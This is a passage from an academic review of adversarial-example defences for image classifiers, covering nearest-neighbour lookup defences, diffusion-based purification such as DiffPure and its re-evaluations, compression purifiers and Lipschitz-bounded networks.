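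After 2018, researchers who proposed defences increasingly designed their own adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to the defence. Running BPDA and EOT with default settings would therefore not establish whether a lookup defence is robust. The attacker has to work out which part of the search determines the answer and design the attack to target that part.

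### Web-scale search against an informed attacker

Dubey and colleagues designed two attacks on their own defence. In both, the attacker uses a database of images to imitate the defender's search.

The feature-space attack aims at the search. The attacker finds the test image's 50 nearest neighbours x₁, …, x₅₀ and changes the image so as to

maximise Σⱼ ‖φ(xⱼ) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where φ computes the features that the search compares. This pushes the image away from its original neighbours until the search returns different ones. Since φ is an ordinary network, the attacker never has to differentiate the search itself.

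The neighbour-prediction attack adds the loss gradients of the 50 neighbours, weighted by 0.05, to the ordinary PGD gradient. Each neighbour's gradient is computed at its own pixels, and Dubey and colleagues fix the set of neighbours before the attack begins. As they write the formula, the added gradients are therefore the same at every step and contain no information about how changing the test image would affect the search, which makes the attack a doubtful test of the defence.

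In the full white-box test, the attacker had the classifier, the feature extractor and the same billion images as the defender. Dubey and colleagues conclude that their defences "break in pure white-box settings". Ten attack steps were enough to break them, although even the feature-space attack is fairly crude. It moves an image away from its neighbours without aiming at any wrong class, so the image may end up among other pictures of the same kind of object. An attack that moved the image toward a chosen wrong class would probably work better.

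Dubey and colleagues then gave the attacker random subsets of the defender's 500 million images. The defence grew weaker as the subset grew. In another test, the attacker and defender each had 500 million images, and only the overlap between their databases varied. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap increased, but the defence remained effective when the databases had few images in common.

From this they argue that keeping the database secret protects the model in practice. They accept that such "security-by-obfuscation" fails against a true white-box attacker, but point out that few attackers could obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. The overlap test partly supports them. An attacker who knew the network and how the defence worked, but had a different collection of the same size, did much worse than one with the defender's own images.

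However, the test covers only one way of using the attacker's images. The feature-space attack moves an image away from 50 particular neighbours, but it may not move it away from 50 others nearby in the defender's database. A more careful attacker could draw many random subsets from a private collection and average the gradients over them, as in EOT, to find a change that works against databases of that kind in general. The overlap test does not rule this out. The same attack would also suit a defence that picks a random part of the database for each query, because it already averages over such choices.

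The secret is also weak because the images are public. An attacker who knows the recipe can collect images from the same site with the same roughly 1,500 hashtags, and any overlap helps. An attacker may not need the images at all, because decision-based attacks use only the system's final answers. They start from an image that the system already misclassifies and move it toward the original, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. Dubey and colleagues' black-box test used adversarial images made against a smaller network, so it provides little evidence about decision-based attacks.

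Zhao and Cho provide some evidence in favour of the defence. Their retrieval-augmented network resisted a decision-based attack better than the other four attacks they tried. But the decision-based attack was an early one from 2017, and for ImageNet they tested it on only 200 images.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

The clearest evidence on lookup defences comes from *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), a defence that its inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, had already tried to attack adaptively. The defence finds the training images nearest to a test image at every layer of a network, then adds up the votes of their labels across the layers. It also gives each prediction a credibility score by counting the neighbours that disagree with the winning class and comparing this number with the usual numbers for held-out clean images. They hoped that adversarial examples would have low credibility,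 so that the system could detect them.

Their adaptive attack picks a "guide", the image from another class whose first-layer features are most similar to the test image's. It then changes the test image until its first-layer features are close to the guide's. This assumes that two images that match at the first layer will also match at later ones, and so have the same neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that this requirement is stricter than necessary, because the test image only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class and does not have to resemble any particular image.

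Their own attack aims at the votes directly. A training image xᵢ votes at a layer if its distance from the test image is below a threshold η, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. This yes-or-no rule has no useful gradient, so Sitawarin and Wagner replace it with a sigmoid, σ, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. The attacker then looks for a δ within the budget that will

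minimise Σ over images i and layers l of wᵢ · σ( ‖f_l(xᵢ) − f_l(x + δ)‖ − η_l )

Here f_l gives the features at layer l. The weight wᵢ is +1 for images of the attacker's target class and −1 for images of the true class. Minimising the sum brings target-class images inside the threshold and pushes true-class images outside it. The sigmoid also removes the influence of images far from the threshold, which are unlikely to gain or lose a vote.

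The experiment tested a copy of the defence that stored 60,000 MNIST training images and looked up 75 neighbours per layer. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Attack on deep k-nearest neighbours | Accuracy | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | – |
| Guide image, ℓ∞ budget 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 |
| Smoothed votes, ℓ∞ budget 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 |
| Guide image, ℓ2 penalty | 16.02% | 3.46 |
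| Smoothed votes, ℓ2 penalty | 0% | 2.16 |

At the same ℓ∞ budget, changing the attack lowers the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours by more than 71 percentage points. The defence is much less robust than an adversarially trained network, though it had seemed nearly as robust. Wang and Osher report 96.09% accuracy for a small adversarially trained network on MNIST after 100 steps of iterated FGSM at the larger budget of ε = 0.3. The two tests differ in network and attack, but hardly enough to explain a gap of nearly 79 points. In a few cases, the attack on deep k-nearest neighbours may have changed the digit itself, for example by closing the top of a 4 so that it looked like a 9.

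Credibility scores did not reliably detect adversarial images. Clean images had a mean score of 0.66, while images with the smallest successful ℓ2 changes had a mean of 0.05, low enough for a system to detect. But when Sitawarin and Wagner allowed a larger fixed ℓ2 change of about 3.4, accuracy was 0.59% and mean credibility rose to 0.38. They found that a threshold strict enough to reject these images would also reject many clean ones.

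Even this attack overestimated the robustness of neighbour-based classifiers. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, measured the error for a plain nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, where a slow algorithm can find the smallest change that alters the prediction. On a test with 3s and 5s from MNIST, the smallest change had a mean ℓ2 length of 2.48. The 2019 attack found changes averaging 3.43, or 39% more, while an improved attack found changes averaging 2.75, or 11% more. The exact method took 30 hours and the improved attack about five minutes.

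The 2020 attack improved on the 2019 attack mostly by following the neighbour search more closely. The 2019 attack chose its training images and threshold once, at the start, but the neighbours change as the test image moves, so those choices become outdated. The 2020 attack recomputes both at regular intervals and also tracks the nearest images of the true class. It makes several attempts, some starting from a nearby image of a wrong class, because an attack that starts at the clean image can get stuck.

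Sitawarin and Wagner ran the improved attack on deep k-nearest neighbours, on a version that searches only one layer, and on their own MNIST rebuild of Dubey and colleagues' defence. They report that all three can look robust under a weaker attack, but that none appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network under the stronger one. The rebuilt defence is a limited stand-in for the original, since it used a small network and a plain average of the neighbours' outputs. The result still shows that the design itself provides no robustness that survives when the attacker knows the stored images.

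The single-layer version comes from *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), which argues for lookups over smooth models. A nearest-neighbour classifier can give different answers to two very similar images from different classes because its answer may change abruptly between them, while a network that barely responds to small changes cannot. This is true, and the abrupt change may well improve clean accuracy. But it cannot make both images robust, because any image closer to the change than the perturbation budget is open to attack.

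### What the PeerNets tests measured

The PeerNets results come from weaker tests than the results on deep k-nearest neighbours. Even on the undefended ResNet-32, the iterated gradient attack of Svoboda and colleagues changed only 59% of predictions, whereas single-step FGSM changed 89.7% with the same images and ε. An iterated attack should do at least as well as a single step on an ordinary network, so this one was not working properly.

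This attack fails on two in five undefended images, possibly because of its update rule. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, but this attack adds ε times the raw gradient, which can be tiny when the network is confident. A defence that flattens the output near a test image would shrink these steps further and look more robust than it is. Since the attack often fails even without a defence, we cannot use it to measure how robust the defended network is.

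Svoboda and colleagues do not state the scale of ε, but their results suggest that pixels range from 0 to 255 and ε is a fraction of that range. They report that successful changes at ε = 0.1 had a mean ℓ2 length of 28.55 for the ordinary network and 102.11 for the defended one. If pixels ranged from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values in an image by 0.1 would give a length of only 5.54. On this reading, ε = 0.1 allows changes of 25.5 brightness steps, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8, and ε = 0.01 allows about 2.5, less than a third of it. None of the reported FGSM budgets is close to the usual one, so it is hard to compare the results with those of other defences.

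At ε = 1.0 the attack can change the image by an effectively unlimited amount, yet FGSM still failed on 8.8% of images for PeerNets and 1.1% for the ordinary network. No classifier can be robust to an unlimited change, so these failures must come from the attack. The higher failure rate for PeerNets is a sign that its gradients are less useful to the attack, although a single-step attack would probably not succeed on every image even against an ordinary network.

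Svoboda and colleagues average the network's predictions over random sets of peers, but do not describe averaging the attacker's gradients. An adaptive attack would apply EOT to the peer sets, take full-sized steps and replace the selection of the ten nearest pixels with a smooth weighting over more pixels. The random peers may hinder the attack little, because accuracy under the universal perturbation hardly changed between one peer set and ten. This suggests that different sets give similar predictions and that a few draws per step would be enough. The selection of neighbours is probably harder to approximate, because it happens separately for every pixel at two layers.

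### Missing gradients in the retrieval and WNLL tests

Zhao and Cho credit part of their defence's robustness to its non-differentiable search engine. By the reasoning behind BPDA, that part should disappear once an attacker finds a good stand-in for the search.

Their experiments never test this, because neither of their two scenarios has an attacker who attacks the search and the final classifier together. In the first scenario, the attacker has access to everything except the search engine and its images. In the second, which produced the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures in the previous section, the attacker attacks only the network that produces the search features.

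On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, changing from FGSM to its iterated version reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 42.09% to 11.17% in the second scenario, with perturbations of ℓ2 length about 0.8. The same change reduced the accuracy of the retrieval-augmented network with ten neighbours and local mixup only from 68.72% to 65.50%. The extra steps seem to have lost most of their benefit because they were tuned to a classifier that the defended system does not use.

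An attacker would probably do best to change which images the search returns, and the smoothed-vote attack does almost exactly this. An attacker could adapt it to make the search return images of a chosen class, while using the exact gradient for the attention weights.

The WNLL tests come closer to a proper adaptive attack, because Wang and Osher take a substitute gradient from the linear layer, which amounts to a form of BPDA. But the linear layer is a weak substitute. It was trained to classify the same features rather than to reproduce the WNLL's outputs, and its gradient contains no information about the template images near a particular test image.

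If the stand-in were good, the white-box attack should clearly beat an attack made without using the WNLL. Wang and Osher also ran a black-box attack, in which they crafted images against an ordinary softmax network and passed them to the WNLL version. On their adversarially trained 56-layer network, the black-box attack was slightly stronger than the white-box attack under FGSM (60.00% accuracy against 60.50%) and under 20 steps of iterated FGSM (57.94% against 58.19%). Wang and Osher nevertheless describe the black-box attacks as less effective. That is true of this network at 100 steps, and of a wider network in every test, where the gap was 4 points at 20 steps. The two reversals are small enough to be chance, but if a white-box attack only matches a black-box one, access to the defence has added little.

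An attacker could do better, because the WNLL has an exact gradient wherever the set of neighbours stays the same. The layer finds the labels u by solving a system of linear equations, Mu = b, in which M and b depend smoothly on the features. Differentiating both sides gives

∂u = M⁻¹(∂b − ∂M · u)

so the attacker can obtain the gradient by solving one more linear system of the same size. Wang and Osher attack batches of 500 test images with 500 template images, and a system with 500 unknowns is easy to solve. They call this gradient difficult to compute, which may be true inside a training loop that runs for hundreds of passes over the data. It is much less of an obstacle to someone attacking a finished model.

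## Purifying with a diffusion model, and the attacks on it

A purifier can replace its reference set of training images with the weights of a generative model, a network trained on those images to produce new ones of the same kind. The defender then has no database to search or keep secret. A generative purifier usually has a useful gradient, which a search lacks, but the gradient runs through so many random steps that attackers long had to approximate it.

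### Early generative purifiers

Two such purifiers appeared in 2018. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a short list of numbers into an image. The defence searches for the list whose image is closest to the input and classifies that image instead. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and moves each input pixel to a more probable value nearby.

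Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked both PixelDefend and Defense-GAN in the same year. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that PixelDefend classifies 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 9% after an attack with BPDA and EOT. Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, but they found adversarial examples among its generator's own outputs, which even a perfect search would leave unchanged.

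Nie and colleagues tested three purifiers built on a newer, better GAN. The task was to detect eyeglasses in celebrity portraits, with an attack budget of 16/255. Accuracy under BPDA and EOT ranged from 10.80% to 75.00%, depending on how the purifier matched the input to a generated image. Their own purifier, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and scored 90.63%.

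### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, the trainer takes a clean image, adds Gaussian noise z at a random level t between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to predict the noise from the noisy image xₜ:

minimise the average of ‖z − z_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

Removing the best possible noise prediction from xₜ gives an average of all the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by how probable each one is. The lookup defences compute the same kind of average over stored images, but the diffusion network computes it using its weights θ.

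To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and removes it in many small steps. DiffPure starts partway along, from the image that it has to clean:

1. It adds noise up to a chosen level t*, giving x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. The factor α is 1 at t = 0 and falls almost to 0 at t = 1.
2. It runs the reverse process from t* back to 0. At each step, the network estimates the score, the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest. The process moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise.
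3. An ordinary classifier, trained without any defence, labels the result.

For their main ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 and ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 512 test images with ε = 8/255. With DiffPure purifying its inputs, WideResNet-28-10, a common classifier, kept 70.64% accuracy. The best network of that size adversarially trained without extra data scored 65.24%.

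DiffPure also seemed to resist attacks that an adversarially trained network had not been trained on. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, but only 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1 and 4.8% under an attack that shifts pixels slightly. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three attacks. This breadth is the design's main attraction, since the diffusion model never trains on attacks and works with any classifier. But all these figures come from attacks that used gradients later found to be poor.

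### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much destroys the image's content. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images falls steadily as t* rises, while robust accuracy first rises and then falls. Under BPDA and EOT, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same trade-off on ImageNet.

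Nie and colleagues support the choice of t* with two theorems. The first proves that as clean and attacked images both receive more noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a measure of how easily one can tell them apart, never increases. The theorem doesn't establish how much the divergence falls, and at t* = 0.1 a large attack is still far from erased.

With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at that level, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. The budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on this scale, about a fifth of the noise at a typical pixel. But the attack coordinates its changes across all 3,072 numbers in the image, while the noise is independent at each one. A perturbation that uses the full budget has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5, or 3.3 after multiplication by √α, and the noise along any single direction has a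 standard deviation of 0.32. The attack therefore moves the image by about ten standard deviations in its own direction. The added noise hides the perturbation from the eye, but the reverse process has to remove much of it.

The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original:

‖g(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + terms that grow with t*

Nie and colleagues use this bound to argue that t* must stay small. The length of the attack, ‖δ‖, remains in the bound at every noise level. The theorem therefore accounts for the loss of content but does not prove that purification removes any of the attack, so the case for removal depends on experiments.

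### Projection or randomness

There are two explanations for why DiffPure works. One is projection, as described in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which presents a similar purifier called GDMP. A model trained only on clean images tends to move noisy images toward the region of clean images, so it removes the attack along with the noise. GDMP purifies the image several times so that later passes might remove what survived earlier ones.

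The other explanation is randomness, which forces an attacker to find one change that works for most of the paths the purifier might take. Nie and colleagues tested this by replacing the random reverse process with a deterministic version that adds no fresh noise. On clean images, the deterministic version scored 90.79% and the random one 89.02%, so both returned images that the classifier could recognise. Under AutoAttack, the deterministic version scored 39.86% and the random one 70.64%. If moving images toward the manifold were enough, the two should have scored about the same under attack.

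This is weaker evidence for randomness than it appears, because random steps also make it harder to run the attack properly. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) made a similar comparison with a stronger attack. At t* = 0.1, the random sampler kept 44.77% accuracy, about 26 points less than in the earlier comparison, and its deterministic counterpart kept 37.15%, less than 3 points lower than before. At t* = 0.2, the figures were 50.43% and 51.29%. Lee and Kim did not repeat the earlier test exactly, since they used different samplers with only five denoising steps. Their results still suggest that most of the 31-point gap came from the difficulty of attacking a random defence, though randomness may give a small real benefit at low noise.

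### Why the attack is hard to run

Backpropagation needs the network's intermediate results from every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps in the reverse process. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps on a 40-gigabyte graphics card, whereas DiffPure takes about 100. BPDA avoids this problem, and before 2022 most purifiers of this kind were not tested against any stronger attack.

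Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation that retraces the reverse process. Its memory use does not grow with the number of steps, and they describe the result as a full gradient. The gradient is exact in theory, but the method reconstructs the intermediate images rather than storing them, and numerical errors make the reconstructions differ from the original images.

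Lee and Kim use SODEF, a defence without diffusion, to show how misleading this can be. The classifier scored 53.69% without SODEF. With SODEF, it scored 57.76% under an attack with adjoint gradients, an apparent improvement, but only 49.28% under an attack with ordinary backpropagation, so the defence had made the classifier worse.

For DiffPure, the attacker computes gradients through a surrogate process, which is a shortened reverse process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The resulting adversarial image then has to fool the purifier with all its steps.

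Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient. The attacker stores only the image and the random noise at each step. Working back from the classifier, the attacker then recomputes one step at a time and applies the chain rule:

∂loss/∂xₜ = ∂loss/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

where xₜ₋₁ is the image one step closer to the purified result. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), who built their MEFA attack on this technique in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that it doubles the running time and keeps memory constant.

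The purifier's randomness multiplies the computation an attack needs. A PGD attack with 200 iterations and 20 EOT samples runs the purifier 4,000 times per image. If each run takes 100 steps, that is 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion network, plus the backward passes. Researchers therefore test on only a few hundred images. With 512 images, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of two or three points between papers is weak evidence that one defence is better.

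### The re-evaluations

The main attacks on DiffPure since 2023 include those of Lee and Kim, *DiffAttack* (2023) and MEFA. The table lists results for the same defence and classifier on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Every attack uses EOT. In their measurements, Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over 50 runs of the purifier.

| Attack on DiffPure | Images | Gradient | Accuracy |
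|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues | 512 | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| PGD, Lee and Kim | 512 | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, Lee and Kim | 512 | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| PGD, Lee and Kim | 512 | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack*, rerun by Du and colleagues | 510 | Segment by segment | 61.57% |
| BPDA, Du and colleagues | 510 | Stand-in | 86.08% |
| PGD, Du and colleagues | 510 | Exact | 41.76% |

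In the 2023 tests, the results depended on both the gradient and the attack. PGD did no better than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but almost 17 points better with surrogate gradients. AutoAttack is not well suited to random defences, although it has a version meant for them. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) points out that Nie and colleagues sometimes found that version less effective than the standard one, and uses PGD with exact gradients instead.

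Lee and Kim's attack reduced GDMP's accuracy even more, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. GDMP pulls the purified image toward the input to preserve its content, but the input also contains the adversarial perturbation. The strongest form of this guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% and cut robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%. Under BPDA, the versions with and without guidance all scored about 75%, so BPDA did not reveal this loss of robustness.

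Using the new attack, Lee and Kim also found that adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier makes it less robust, the opposite of what Nie and colleagues had reported. One such classifier scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with t* = 0.1 and 52.97% with t* = 0.2. A likely reason is that the classifier had learned to resist small changes to natural images, while the purifier gave it slightly distorted ones.

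*DiffAttack* followed later in 2023. It saves memory by splitting the reverse process into segments and recomputing each when needed. It also adds a deviated-reconstruction loss, which pushes the intermediate images away from where purification should take them. This gives the attacker a signal partway through the process instead of only at the end, where the gradient may have faded. The loss worked better when applied at time steps spread evenly over the process than when applied only at the start or end.

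*DiffAttack* reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but when Du and colleagues reran the attack, they measured 55.49% after purifying each attacked image once and 61.57% over 50 runs. They argue that an evaluation overstates an attack if it counts an image as broken at the first random failure. They describe *DiffAttack*'s gradients as exact in one place and adjoint-based in another, so it is poor evidence about what exact gradients can do.

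*ADBM* (2024) provides better evidence. It attacked DiffPure with checkpointed gradients, 200 PGD iterations and 20 EOT samples. With a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, robust accuracy was 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original paper and 51.13% in Lee and Kim's 2023 test, which used surrogate gradients. The 2023 test had therefore already found most of the drop in accuracy.

Du and colleagues reached a similar result, 41.76%, on the smaller classifier with 100 iterations. This is about five points below Lee and Kim's figure, but the two tests used different images, so chance could account for part of the difference. The exact gradient made far more difference to another type of purifier, an energy-based model that cleans an image in 1,500 small random steps. Its reported accuracy was 54.90% under BPDA. Du and colleagues trained a version with smoother activations, which scored 49.80%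 under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients.

Estimates of robust accuracy fell later on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% for a ResNet-50 classifier with an attack budget of 4/255. Lee and Kim still found 38.71%, but they ran only 20 PGD iterations. Du and colleagues ran 50 with exact gradients and found 22%. For a wider classifier, they found 34%, where Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39%. Du and colleagues used only 100 images, so the standard error is four to five points, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 38.71% to 22%.

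DiffPure's resistance to small ℓ2 attacks has held up much better. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58%, Lee and Kim 79.45%, and Du and colleagues 77.65% with exact gradients and 50 runs. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations more than three times as large in ℓ2 norm. DiffPure removes small perturbations fairly reliably, and the original claims were wrong mainly about larger ones.

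An attacker who ignores these norms can do much better. DiffBreak (Kassis et al., 2025) makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them with a measure of how different two images look to people. *TARO* (2026), which presents a newer purifier, used this attack against a version of DiffPure with an updated diffusion model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.0%, with 64 images, three trials, 100 attack steps and 20 EOT samples.

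This result is evidence against the claim that DiffPure protects against unseen types of attack, but it isn't directly comparable with the figures for 8/255, because the attack can change individual pixels by more than that. Gaussian noise mainly hides fine detail and leaves broad patterns visible, so a purifier that adds a little noise should have the most trouble with smooth changes.

### Voting and repeated queries

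With a randomized purifier, a classifier may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Du and colleagues evaluated DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. With one purification per image, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. Averaging over 50 runs narrowed the range to 55.00%–58.33%.

A defender can also average, by purifying each image many times and taking a majority vote. Voting makes the most common answer even more likely. If 60% of runs give the right label, a vote over 51 runs is right about 93% of the time, but if only 40% do, the vote is right about 7% of the time. Voting therefore helps on clean images, where most runs succeed, but not on images where the attacker has made most runs fail.

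The experiments fit this pattern. Lee and Kim found that combining 40 runs at t* = 0.2 raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points and left robust accuracy about the same. In the exact-gradient test by Du and colleagues, going from one run to 50 raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 88.82% to 93.33% but lowered its ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76%. Against the weaker ℓ2 attack, the same change raised robust accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%. A large gain from voting under attack may therefore indicate that the attack is weak.

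Voting also protects against repeated attempts, a benefit these figures don't measure. Suppose a purifier fails on an attacked image in one run out of ten. It scores 90% on such images in a test that submits each image once, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. For a system that allows repeated attempts, such as an upload filter, it may be right to count the first random failure after all. A vote over many runs almost removes this risk for images that most runs classify correctly, but it requires running a slow purifier many times for every input.

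### Newer purifiers

Along with their attack, Lee and Kim proposed a replacement for DiffPure that purifies the image eight times, gently at first and more strongly in the last two passes, and combines ten such runs. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, nine points above DiffPure under the same kind of attack but about ten points below the best adversarially trained network of the same size. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object that Lee and Kim tested the new defence only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, rather than designing an attack for it. The gradients in their test were also approximate. Accuracy under BPDA was 88.40%, mostly because BPDA is a weak attack on this kind of defence.

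*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure does. To stop the reverse process from drifting to a different class, it pulls the image toward a target near the input. The target lies in a random direction from the input, at a distance between two set limits. Because the input may carry an attack, the pull weakens as the noise disappears and stops before the end. If it continued to the end, the process would rebuild the attack and robust accuracy would be close to zero.

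NADD takes fewer than 38 steps, few enough for Nguyen and colleagues to backpropagate through the whole process. Under an attack with 200 PGD iterations and 20 EOT samples, it kept 59.52% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Its robustness is therefore better supported than DiffPure's was at publication. NADD is also faster, taking 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on one high-end graphics card, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's purifier.

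The ImageNet record that Nguyen and colleagues claim is less well supported. They compare NADD's 44.23% under AutoAttack with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier, but Lee and Kim measured theirs with PGD and EOT, which is usually the stronger attack on random purifiers. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack, nearly 12 points more than under PGD. Nguyen and colleagues also leave attacks designed around their correction step to future work.

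Other recent evaluations vary in strength. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) ran its PGD attacks with five denoising steps and five EOT samples, a much weaker test than the one in *ADBM*, which used 20 samples and exact gradients. *TARO* reports that its purifier is substantially more robust than DiffPure under DiffBreak, including when the attacker prepares the images against DiffPure and transfers them. The direct test used only 64 images, which is too few to settle how much more robust the purifier is.

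### Purifying by realistic compression

Lossy image compression discards detail that people hardly notice, which may include an attack. An early version of this defence used JPEG, but it failed once attackers replaced JPEG's rounding steps with a smooth approximation and computed gradients through it.

Räber and colleagues tested newer compressors, in which one neural network encodes the image and another rebuilds it. Some are designed only to keep the rebuilt image close to the original. Others are also designed for realism, meaning that their outputs as a group should be hard to distinguish from natural images. If compression has removed the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic decoder generates plausible new leaves instead of leaving a blur.

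The attacks on these compressors included PGD, using the true gradient, and BPDA, using a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. Another attack was designed to distort the rebuilt image as much as possible, and another used gradients from the same compressor at a different realism setting. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier under the most effective of these attacks, except for MRIC, which was tested only against PGD. MRIC and CRDR are compressors with adjustable realism, and HiFiC is a realistic relative of Hyperprior.

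| Compressor | ε = 4/255, low realism | ε = 4/255, high realism | ε = 8/255, low realism | ε = 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 0.98% | 11.83% | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% | 8.60% | 21.18% |

Realism improved robustness in every comparison. For MRIC and CRDR, robust accuracy rose steadily as Räber and colleagues increased realism within the same compressor, so other differences between models are unlikely to explain the result. These compressors are also deterministic, so randomness cannot be the cause. The results support the projection account of diffusion purifiers, because a realistic decoder also returns images that resemble natural ones.

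Räber and colleagues conclude that the advantage does not come from gradient masking. Accuracy keeps falling as the perturbation budget grows, to 6.40% for realistic MRIC and 7.98% for realistic CRDR at 16/255, as expected when an attack has usable gradients. But their default attack ran for only ten iterations, compared with the 200 that Lee and Kim used against CIFAR-10 purifiers, and attacking a decoder that invents detail may take more. Even with this short attack, the classifier mislabelled almost four in five images at 8/255 when using the best realistic compressors.

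## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Successive attacks lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy from about 71% to about 42%, though the defence had not changed. A network with a known Lipschitz constant avoids this problem because the constant gives each prediction a radius within which no attack can succeed.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Suppose that layer k has the Lipschitz constant Lₖ. The first layer turns an input change δ into a change of length at most L₁‖δ‖, the second turns that into at most L₂L₁‖δ‖, and so on. For a network with K layers,

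L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm of W. The spectral norm is the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never moves two points farther apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

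To turn L into a certificate, let F_y be the highest class score, F_j any other score and M the margin. A perturbation δ moves the list of scores by an ℓ2 distance of at most L‖δ‖. The gap between F_y and F_j closes fastest if F_y falls and F_j rises by the same amount a. The scores then move a distance of √(a² + a²) = √2·a, while the gap shrinks by 2a, which is √2 times as much. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change as long as

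‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L)

With L = 1, an image with a margin of 0.6 has a certified radius of 0.6/1.414 = 0.424. The usual test radii on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, so this image just passes at the largest. A margin of 0.2 is enough for the smallest. These radii allow only small changes. At 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a step each.

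A large margin alone gives no protection. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 56-layer network with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24. Multiplying a network's scores by ten would not help, because its Lipschitz constant L would grow by the same factor.

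### Why a loose bound costs accuracy

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) notes, so certificates normally use the product of the layers' constants. This product can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the product exceeds one million. This overestimate is largely why ordinary networks have tiny certificates.

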